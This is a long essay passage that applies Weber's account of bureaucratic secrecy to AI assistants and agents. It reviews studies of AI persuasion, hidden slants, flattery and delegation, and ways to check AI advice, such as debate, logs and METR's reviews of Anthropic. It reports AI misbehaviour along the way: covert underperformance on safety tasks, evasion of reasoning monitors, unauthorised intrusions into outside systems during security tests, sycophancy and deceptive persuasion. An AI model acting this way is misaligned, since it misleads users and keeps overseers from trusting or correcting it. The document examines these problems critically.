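The gap is harder to close when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out tasks itself, such as editing files or buying things. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to go through 400 supplier contracts and cancel the ones that have become too expensive. The agent reports that it has cancelled twelve. Only the agent has read all the contracts and dealt with the suppliers, so it has the counterpart of Weber's official information. Unlike a deputy facing a ministry, the shopkeeper owns the files and can open any of them.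 But reading all 400 would take him as long as doing the job himself, so he will probably rely on the report.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses the gap in knowledge between users and AI agents using the economics of delegation and the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Before the work starts, a user cannot easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised job. The gap persists afterwards if the results are hard to measure. Kolt borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can easily see the profit, but will find it much harder to tell whether the agent misled customers to earn it.

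In American law, a human agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows his principal, the person he acts for, would want. In a dispute, he must show that he disclosed enough. Langstaff wanted a similar duty for officials who advise ministers. Kolt thinks it reasonable to expect the same of AI agents, but points out that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows", or whether its answers report that knowledge accurately.

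An agent's report on its own work can also mislead. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how one of the company's models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. Users can sometimes read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported that such models could evade monitoring of this reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to try.

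Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the economics of delegation to public offices that use AI. They draw on earlier research into a dilemma Weber would have recognised. A principal wants a capable agent, but an agent far more capable than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule. They add that a government that replaces its staff with AI may lose the people who could check the system or take the work back, a danger that matters less with human officials. Similarly, a person who stops reading contracts because an assistant always reads them could lose the ability to check the assistant's work or take it back.

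Wuttke and colleagues also recruited 1,201 people in Britain to read descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. When a description mentioned only the benefits of AI, people trusted the government more than when they read about human officials doing the work, but felt more strongly that they were losing control. When it added that the government might become unable to manage without AI, people rated their feeling of lost control at 5.43 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 for human officials. The study measured reactions to descriptions, so it does not show whether governments that use AI lose control.

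### Persuasion through information

Weber had to infer from history how officials' advice affected their masters, but researchers who study AI assistants can assign people to them at random and measure what changes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant in the main groups discussed a political question with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

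The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. They were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. When the researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to one model remained.

Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This fits Weber's idea of domination through knowledge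 fairly well, although some of the model's claims were false.

Overall, about 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the assistant made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. If it takes five minutes to check a claim, checking all 22 would take almost two hours, many times longer than the conversation.

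The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, true or false. This is worrying in a different way, because a user cannot take an unconvincing argument as a sign that its facts are wrong.

These models are now old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of four newer ones on 6,157 people in November 2025. The test included no human persuaders for comparison because earlier models had already outperformed them.

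### From opinions to actions

Talking to an AI model can change people's decisions as well as their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a model about one of eight real petitions or about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. It also made them more willing to give the organisation behind the petition money that they could have given to another charity.

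Supplying facts about the issue changed people's opinions of a petition the most, but was the least effective of eight approaches at getting them to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the approaches raised it by 23.7. Knowledge therefore seems to explain much less of an assistant's influence over what people do than over what they think.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This may not count as steering, because someone who favours nuclear disarmament may be content, on reflection, to have signed a petition for it. The experiment shows that an assistant can get people to act, but it is weaker evidence that an assistant can get them to act against their own judgement. Signing a petition also takes very little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation.

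### Assistants with a hidden slant

An official who wants to steer a minister would rather look neutral than argue openly. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, an AI assistant with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no slant. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the assistant a first budget, discussed it, and could then change it.

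Democrats with a conservative assistant cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with a liberal assistant cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The slanted assistants used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative assistant stressed safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed equality and help for vulnerable residents.

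About 54 per cent of the people with a slanted assistant noticed the slant, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it protected them. In the advice model described earlier, a minister who knows his official's bias can allow for it. Real people may be worse at this than the minister in the model, although the groups in the study were small. The people who noticed may also have differed from the rest in other ways, because the researchers could not assign noticing at random.

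Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a hidden slant in an AI assistant during ordinary use. They built their own assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it, first for four weeks without any slant and then for eight more weeks. In one group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

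After eight weeks, opinions in this group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers usually vary. Another group used the assistant without the slant and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden slant would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21.

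The hidden slant had few chances to influence users. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in the group never saw it do so. But this does not fully explain the small effect. Users whose habits gave the assistant the most chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many of these conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably weak arguments. Users with the slanted assistant also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

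This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily change its users' politics without their noticing, but it bears only partly on Weber's problem. A minister asks his officials about a decision he has to make, while most of these users had not asked about basic income. A smaller experiment on the same platform is closer to the minister's situation. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an assistant, and for some users the assistant had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of passing remarks, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks about a pension may be easier still to steer, since he often has no earlier opinion to defend.

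### Users who hand over the decision

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use an assistant when no experimenter chooses the topic. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Language models classified and summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy. The researchers looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, and for ones in which users left moral judgements, or decisions that depended on their own values, to the assistant.

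Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

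Some users repeatedly asked the assistant what to write to a romantic partner. It gave them the exact wording and told them how many hours to wait before sending it. They seemed to use these messages almost unchanged. Some who sent such messages came back and said they regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

Weber complained that officials took over the choice of goals, but these users willingly let the assistant choose for them. An assistant may well know more than a user about pension rules, but reading more would not make it an expert on whether she should forgive her sister.

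The study mostly measured risk, because the researchers saw single conversations and not what people did next. A user who asks for a verdict on her marriage may also talk to three friends before she acts. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and patients sensibly do it with doctors. They also found that, among conversations users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell why. Different people may have started to leave ratings.

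### Flattery

When an assistant risked giving a user false beliefs, it often did so by agreeing too readily with something the user already thought, and seldom by inventing the belief. For example, some users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were following them, and the assistant treated technical faults and coincidences as confirmation.

Weber feared officials who pursued their own purposes. A flattering assistant has the opposite fault, because it agrees with its master so readily that he learns little from it, though he may become more confident. Suppose 100 tenants each think that their landlord has broken the lease, and 60 of them are right. An assistant agrees with 57 of those 60, but also with 34 of the 40 who are wrong. A tenant it agrees with has a 57 in 91 chance of being right, or about 63 per cent, which is hardly better than the 60 per cent she started with.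 But if she thinks the assistant would agree with only 8 of the 40, she will put her chance at 57 in 65, or about 88 per cent, and may take her landlord to court.

Assistants flatter partly because of how companies train them. A common method is to collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. People often like to hear that they are right. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. They also tested a model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes ranked the riskier answer higher.

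Ratings are an especially poor guide when the people who give them cannot judge the answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with models that are now out of date. Training on human approval made the models better at convincing time-pressed evaluators that wrong answers were right, but not at answering correctly. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they had some openly available models write at least twelve possible replies at each turn and send the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although no one had asked for less accuracy.

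An assistant trained to win approval tends to tell users what they already believe, much as a timid official who fears dismissal does with his minister. A minister who wants candour can protect the officials who contradict him, but one user who rewards disagreement has little influence on an assistant trained on many other people's ratings.

### No career, but a maker

An official has a salary, hopes of promotion and a profession whose standing he wants to protect. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that Weber's kind of bureaucracy relies on such interests, because it controls officials through rewards and penalties that people care about. An AI assistant has no career to lose, so the threat of dismissal does not work on it in the same way. Unlike some of Frederick the Great's councillors, it also has no land to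 protect.

The makers of AI assistants have their own interests. Kolt wrote that there is limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, and that profit-making companies build the most advanced ones. He concluded that such agents do not by default give their users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of a human agent. A company that sold advertising, for example, would gain if its assistant steered users towards an advertiser's insurance policies.

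Competition gives companies some reason to resist this temptation, because users can change assistants much more easily than a minister can change his ministry. But it helps only if users notice the slant. A company can use a single hidden instruction to slant the advice given to far more people than any official could reach. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were obvious, but a preference for one insurer would be much harder to spot.

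Even an assistant with no slant could make advice more uniform. Schmitz and Bryson discuss the argument that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that a government would lose this protection if it relied on AI systems that all behaved alike. The Prussian civil service had a similar weakness because its officials were uniformly conservative.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute rejects the comparison with a self-interested official, calling it a category error to think that language models are developing into self-motivated agents. It argues that they resemble markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a complicated world to manageable summaries. An assistant would then be less like an official than like a ministry's whole system of forms and statistics. Summaries leave things out, and statistical models become more accurate in common cases by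 becoming less accurate in rare ones, sometimes without any warning. A tenant with an unusual lease might therefore get an answer that applies to most leases but not to hers.

Part of Weber's argument still holds despite this objection, because advice that nobody can check is dangerous even when it is honest, as it was for Kennedy. Wuttke and colleagues likewise argue that an AI system can depart from what a government wants because of flawed data or badly defined objectives, even without self-interest. But Weber was writing about domination, which requires errors that favour somebody. If an assistant's mistakes don't consistently favour anyone, the tenant has received bad advice, but nobody has gained power over her.

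### Unreadable workings and hidden instructions

The officials Weber described could disclose what they kept secret, but a company often cannot disclose the reasons behind its language model's answers. Engineers can inspect every calculation the model makes, but they often cannot translate the calculations into reasons that a person would understand. No rule keeps these reasons secret, and no court could order the company to hand them over, because the company does not have them either. An assistant can explain its answer when asked, but the explanation is another answer and may not describe how it arrived at the first one.

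Schmitz and Bryson dispute the common description of AI as necessarily opaque. They point to existing transparency standards and argue that organisations can choose systems whose work people can check. This can be true even if the engineers cannot explain how a model works, because a record of what an agent did need not include that explanation. The shopkeeper with 400 contracts mainly needs to know which ones the agent opened, what each cost and what it wrote to the suppliers. A reliable log would show all of this even if nobody understood the model.

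A company's hidden instructions, on the other hand, are a secret in Weber's full sense, because the company writes them, knows what they contain and could publish them. It may have a functional reason to keep them from competitors, which Weber accepted for private firms, but it could use the same reason to hide an instruction to favour an advertiser. Users then have the same difficulty as the deputy who wanted to see the navy's file. They are better placed in one respect, because a slant has to appear in the answers. Outsiders can look for it by asking the assistant the same question thousands of times, which no deputy could do with a minister's adviser.

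### An adviser that can teach

Officials had little reason to turn their minister into an expert, and in Aghion and Tirole's model they sometimes gain by keeping him ignorant. An AI assistant can explain a lease clause to a tenant as often as she asks, in simpler words each time, and then give her the landlord's side of the argument. If the explanations are accurate, she understands the lease better and is less of a dilettante in Weber's sense.

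There is some evidence that conversations with AI can bring people closer to the truth. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. However, these trials measured what people believed, not whether they had become better at judging claims for themselves.

Users may also find it hard to tell teaching from persuasion. In the first petition experiment, opinions moved most in the groups that reported learning the most, with a correlation of 0.87. The participants may well have learned something, but the earlier experiments suggest that a conversation full of factual claims can be very persuasive even when many of the claims are wrong. Users therefore can't reliably judge advice by how much they feel they have learned.

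How well a user can check an assistant's advice depends partly on what she asks. If the tenant asks only whether she may leave early, she has to take the answer on trust. But if she asks which clause prevents it and what each phrase means, she can compare the answer with the lease and show both to someone who knows the law.

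## Ways to check AI advice, for users and for governments

Weber wanted political masters to check their officials by consulting rival experts, reading the files and questioning witnesses under oath. A user of an AI assistant can consult rival experts far more easily than a king could, and can often see the documents behind an answer, but has no power to question the company that made the assistant.

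### Asking a second assistant

Suppose the tenant asks two assistants her question, and each gets one in ten yes-or-no questions about leases wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about one time in 82. If they shared half their mistakes, it would be wrong about one time in 18. She would still gain by asking both, but much less than if their mistakes were unrelated.

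Real assistants share mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A user who consults the two best assistants may therefore get a less independent second opinion than she expects.

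Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends asking a model the same question more than once, because its answers are partly random. If the answers differ, the model is unreliable on that point. But a mistake the model learned from its training texts may well appear every time.

When two advisers want opposite things, each has a reason to correct the other. In a rent dispute, for example, a user can tell one AI assistant to argue for the tenant and another to argue for the landlord. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested such debates with questions about long stories. Two language models had the text, and one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one before human judges who had not read the story. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. The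 models could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations, so the judges saw some verified text as well as the opposing arguments.

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tried a harder subject, factual claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong beliefs. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides judged the claims about 10 per cent more accurately than people who heard only one. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream views and 5 per cent for sceptics. Even so, the human judges were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

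In both experiments the researchers knew the right answer and made sure that somebody argued for it. The tenant cannot be sure that either of her assistants will do so. Both may rely on a law that parliament has since changed, and then she will hear them argue for two different wrong answers.

An assistant can also help a person check another assistant's work. In 2025, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people verify facts in AI answers. AI help made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it included a verdict, an explanation and a level of confidence. They were better at judging how far to trust the help when it gave only search results and evidence. This suggests that the tenant should ask a second assistant to find the relevant clause and the current law, then decide for herself whether they support the first answer.

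### Sources, logs and the time to read them

Access to the documents helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. If the shopkeeper's agent reports that one of his 400 contracts allows cancellation at a month's notice, he can confirm it in a minute by reading the clause. To confirm its report that no other contract allows this, he would have to read the other 399.

Ascher, a lawyer writing about American government agencies, uses this difference to argue that agencies should not use a language model where checking its work would take about as much effort as doing it. A government lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court case, but not that it is consistent with every relevant case. Ascher is unsure about using AI to sort public comments on proposed rules, as agencies increasingly do. An agency that overlooks a significant comment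 may lose in court, but the only sure way to find out whether the AI missed one is to read them all.

Spot checks take less work. If an agency checks 100 of 2,000 AI summaries at random and finds no serious errors, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, which still allows for up to 60 bad summaries. Spot checks may also deter a model less than they deter officials. A ministry that fears an audit has a reason to report honestly even when nobody checks, but a model with no budget or career to lose may not respond to the threat at all. The agency learns how reliable the model is and can replace it, but it can't count on the checks to improve the summaries it didn't read.

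Logs of what agents did are even longer than comment records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with outside evaluators, staff noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

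Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic therefore had little choice but to use AI, although a Claude model reading a transcript may miss the same things that another Claude model missed when it acted. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, people review only about 50 agent runs a week. Staff discovered the fourth incident partly because they had to look through the files to hand them over to outsiders. Weber expected the right of inquiry to work in much the same way.

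### Inspecting the company

Weber remarked that secrets are safer in a firm's books than in public files. This secrecy is an even greater problem when the firm makes an AI adviser that millions of people use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Weber would probably have accepted both as functional reasons for secrecy. The company's alternative is to let outside evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

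The main evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

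The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone could therefore have read all 186 pages of the public version and still trusted the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the internal report, like a parliamentary deputy who may read a ministry's memorandum but not the files behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

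METR had much more access for two assessments, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters because AI that builds better AI could advance too fast for people to supervise. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

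In a carefully worded public statement in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the internal version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Like the British health department's "no conclusive proof", the public wording was defensible but left out what readers most needed to know.

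METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on a ministry that refuses 50 files in identical words. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

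In October Anthropic announced that it would let independent researchers inspect it more closely. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes six METR researchers with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. It gave up any veto over what they publish and limited its redactions to set categories, such as customers' data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had more freedom to redact the November assessment of research speed, from which it could remove any non-public information.

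The comparison with banks fails because of who sends the inspectors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay written before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies.

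METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In May, METR (2026) released a review that found part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The point that METR's authority can be revoked is harder to answer. Weber wanted to give a parliamentary minority the right of inquiry because it had a motive to ask awkward questions and the majority could not stop it. METR may have the motive, but it asks questions at Anthropic's invitation. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used unredacted documents, written questions and staff interviews, much as a parliamentary committee would. But no one testified under oath, and Anthropic could have declined to take part.

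Outside inspection is spreading, but it is still voluntary. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic also had its own assistant check the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model produced its review in 24 minutes, and the review opened with a statement of the model's conflict of interest. No human auditor could read so much so fast, and such a review may catch honest omissions. But it is a weak check on the company, because the company trained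 the reviewer, chose what it could read and decided what to do with the result.

### The emperor's draft replies

Whoever prepares a government's papers can shape its decisions, so a government that lets AI prepare them faces an old problem. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) traces this problem through imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself, but he could not handle all the written reports and requests that officials sent him. A Grand Secretariat developed to read them and suggest replies. Only the emperor could approve a reply or write a different one, but the dynasty's official history, as Niu quotes it, observed that he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

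The secretaries' power was less secure than this suggests, because a drafter has power only while the person who signs, or somebody acting for him, keeps signing. Later Ming emperors often left the vermilion brush to palace eunuchs, whom the secretaries then had to win over, and one emperor let many memorials go unanswered.

Niu's example of routing, or control over which papers arrive and when, comes from the Tang dynasty. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors needed to send military orders quickly and used inner-court eunuchs to carry them. These messengers gradually began to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If they held back a report of famine until he had approved a military campaign, the famine could not affect his decision, even though nobody had altered a word of the report. Niu compares this with software that searches an office's documents and passes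 only the few most relevant to a language model. The user gets an answer based on those documents without knowing what the search left out.

A third case shows how officials can learn not to report the truth. Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the second Qin emperor, presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu likens this to training assistants on human approval, which can teach them to agree with their users. The comparison is strained in one respect, because Zhao Gao meant to frighten the court, while companies that collect ratings get flattery as an unwanted side effect.

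Niu's main argument is that approving a polished draft is much easier than checking it. A minister who receives 40 drafts a day and spends three minutes on each finishes in two hours. If checking a draft against its sources takes an hour, checking them all would take 40 hours. Approving also carries less risk of blame, because an official who wrongly overrules the system must answer for the mistake alone, while one who follows it into an error can point to the system.

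This was true of human drafts too, as the Ming case shows. AI makes it worse by producing more drafts and by removing a useful warning sign, since a language model can write fluently about something it has got wrong. Niu cites the American lawyer who in 2023 gave a court a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers searched for the cases and could not find them. They had a reason to check, which a minister's own staff may not have when the draft suits everyone involved.

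### Fewer failures or fewer reports

Niu also looked for signs of this effect in data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, testing whether AI failures were less likely to become public in a country as its government moved more services online. Niu measured failures with the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from news reports and other public sources, and online services with a United Nations index. Niu compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries could not produce the result.

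As a country's online services improved, it became less likely to have any recorded AI incident in the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the UN's index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, would correspond to a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second method gave a significant result, but it could use only six of the countries. Better online services had no clear relation to the number of incidents per inhabitant.

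Niu rightly presents this as a test of plausibility rather than proof. The index measures how well a state delivers services online, not how much its officials use AI. The database also covers private companies, so a driverless car crash can count as an incident even if no ministry was involved. Better online government services probably wouldn't keep such a crash out of the news.

Even a much stronger correlation would not settle the main question, because the number of recorded failures depends on both how many occur and how many become public. If a government's systems fail 100 times a year and the public hears of one failure in ten, the record shows ten. A reform that halves the failures reduces the recorded number to five. So does a reform that prevents no failures but settles complaints so quietly that the public hears of only one in twenty. A minister who sees only the record cannot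 tell whether a reform made failures less common or just less public.

Niu's two cautionary cases come from countries with highly digital governments. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and dual nationality was one of its indicators. Families it flagged found it almost impossible to clear themselves of suspicion. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against people on welfare and left them to prove they owed nothing. Both schemes did great harm before the governments admitted anything was wrong.

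According to Niu, the Australian system insulated the cabinet from the effects of its policy, but people did much of this themselves. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need new legislation, yet the proposal that went to the cabinet indicated that it would not. This is the kind of official secrecy Weber described. A royal commission uncovered it by obtaining documents and questioning officials and ministers, so Weber's remedy also worked, though years late.

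Fewer scandals can mean that an automated system is failing less often or that its failures are better hidden. To tell which, a government needs an error count that does not depend on complaints. It could have an independent office redo a few hundred randomly chosen decisions by hand each year. If the error rate falls along with the number of scandals, the system has probably improved. If scandals become rarer but the error rate does not fall, someone should find out what is happening to the complaints.

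Niu proposes four safeguards, all of which deliberately slow the work down:

- For important decisions, the system would keep a record of documents it found but left out, with a standard reason for each.
- Officials would have to ask for further evidence, inspect the sources or write down their reasons before approving a high-risk draft.
- A safety office independent of the people who build and improve the system could block its release.
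- Every important draft would come with a critique or an opposing case, and someone would record how the office settled the disagreement.

The record of omissions is the most original of these, because it can help expose a biased selection of documents. A list of sources can't do this, since every document on it may be accurate. An auditor with the excluded documents could test, for example, whether the search regularly drops court rulings that favour claimants, without understanding how the model works. The compulsory critique resembles the old royal councils, where an expert had to defend his paper before colleagues, but it would be less useful if the same model wrote both the draft and the critique. An official with 40 drafts to approve may soon learn to type the same sentence into the box for reasons, so the delays would need spot checks too.

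### Chatbots in the ministries

The public knows little about how ministers use AI. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, describes its attempts to find out. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his rough ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information law, the ministry answered that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

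Both statements can be true only if a digital minister's thoughts are a private matter. Treating them as private creates a new kind of official secret, almost by accident. An official's memorandum goes into a file, where a successor or a committee may find it, but advice that a minister gets from a chatbot on his own account may leave no trace in the ministry, even if it influenced him more than the memorandum did.

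Other public information about AI use in government is just as limited. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by its suggestions, which included specific wording, but he did not name the tool. Swiss newspapers have often mentioned GovGPT, an assistant for federal officials, but official websites do not mention it. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

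Officials use these tools much more than ministers do. In the summer of 2025, Redbox, an assistant built for the British civil service, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it in favour of commercial products. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. According to Ascher, the Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, and the Treasury has a tool to identify regulations for repeal. The cost-cutting team DOGE had earlier proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations.

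AlgorithmWatch also tested prompts like those officials might write. One prompt asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported and named the politician the answer was for. When the researchers replaced a prominent Social Democrat with a prominent Christian Democrat, the model reversed its answer. This did not happen every time, and the tests were small. But some official guidance advises staff to tell the assistant whom a briefing is for. An official who follows this advice may unknowingly get evidence selected to suit the minister, and neither of them would notice without running the prompt again with another name. This would be easier to spot if reviewers saw the prompts along with the answers, as Ascher suggests.

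A minister who consults several officials may get the same chatbot's advice from more than one of them. If five officials put similar questions to similar models, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single answer would. AlgorithmWatch warns that such agreement can look like a consensus.

### An expert outside the department

AI may also help officials' political masters. Weber's minister depended on his department partly because outside experts were scarce and slow. A minister today can question an AI at any hour without his officials knowing. Caputo makes a similar argument for courts and legislatures. American judges mostly check whether an agency followed the right steps, since they cannot judge the science. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted that when he got confused, he went with the agency. The records are also long. In a recent revision of one air-quality limit,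 the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks that AI could let judges and members of Congress question such a record without much time or expense and test the assumptions behind the rule.

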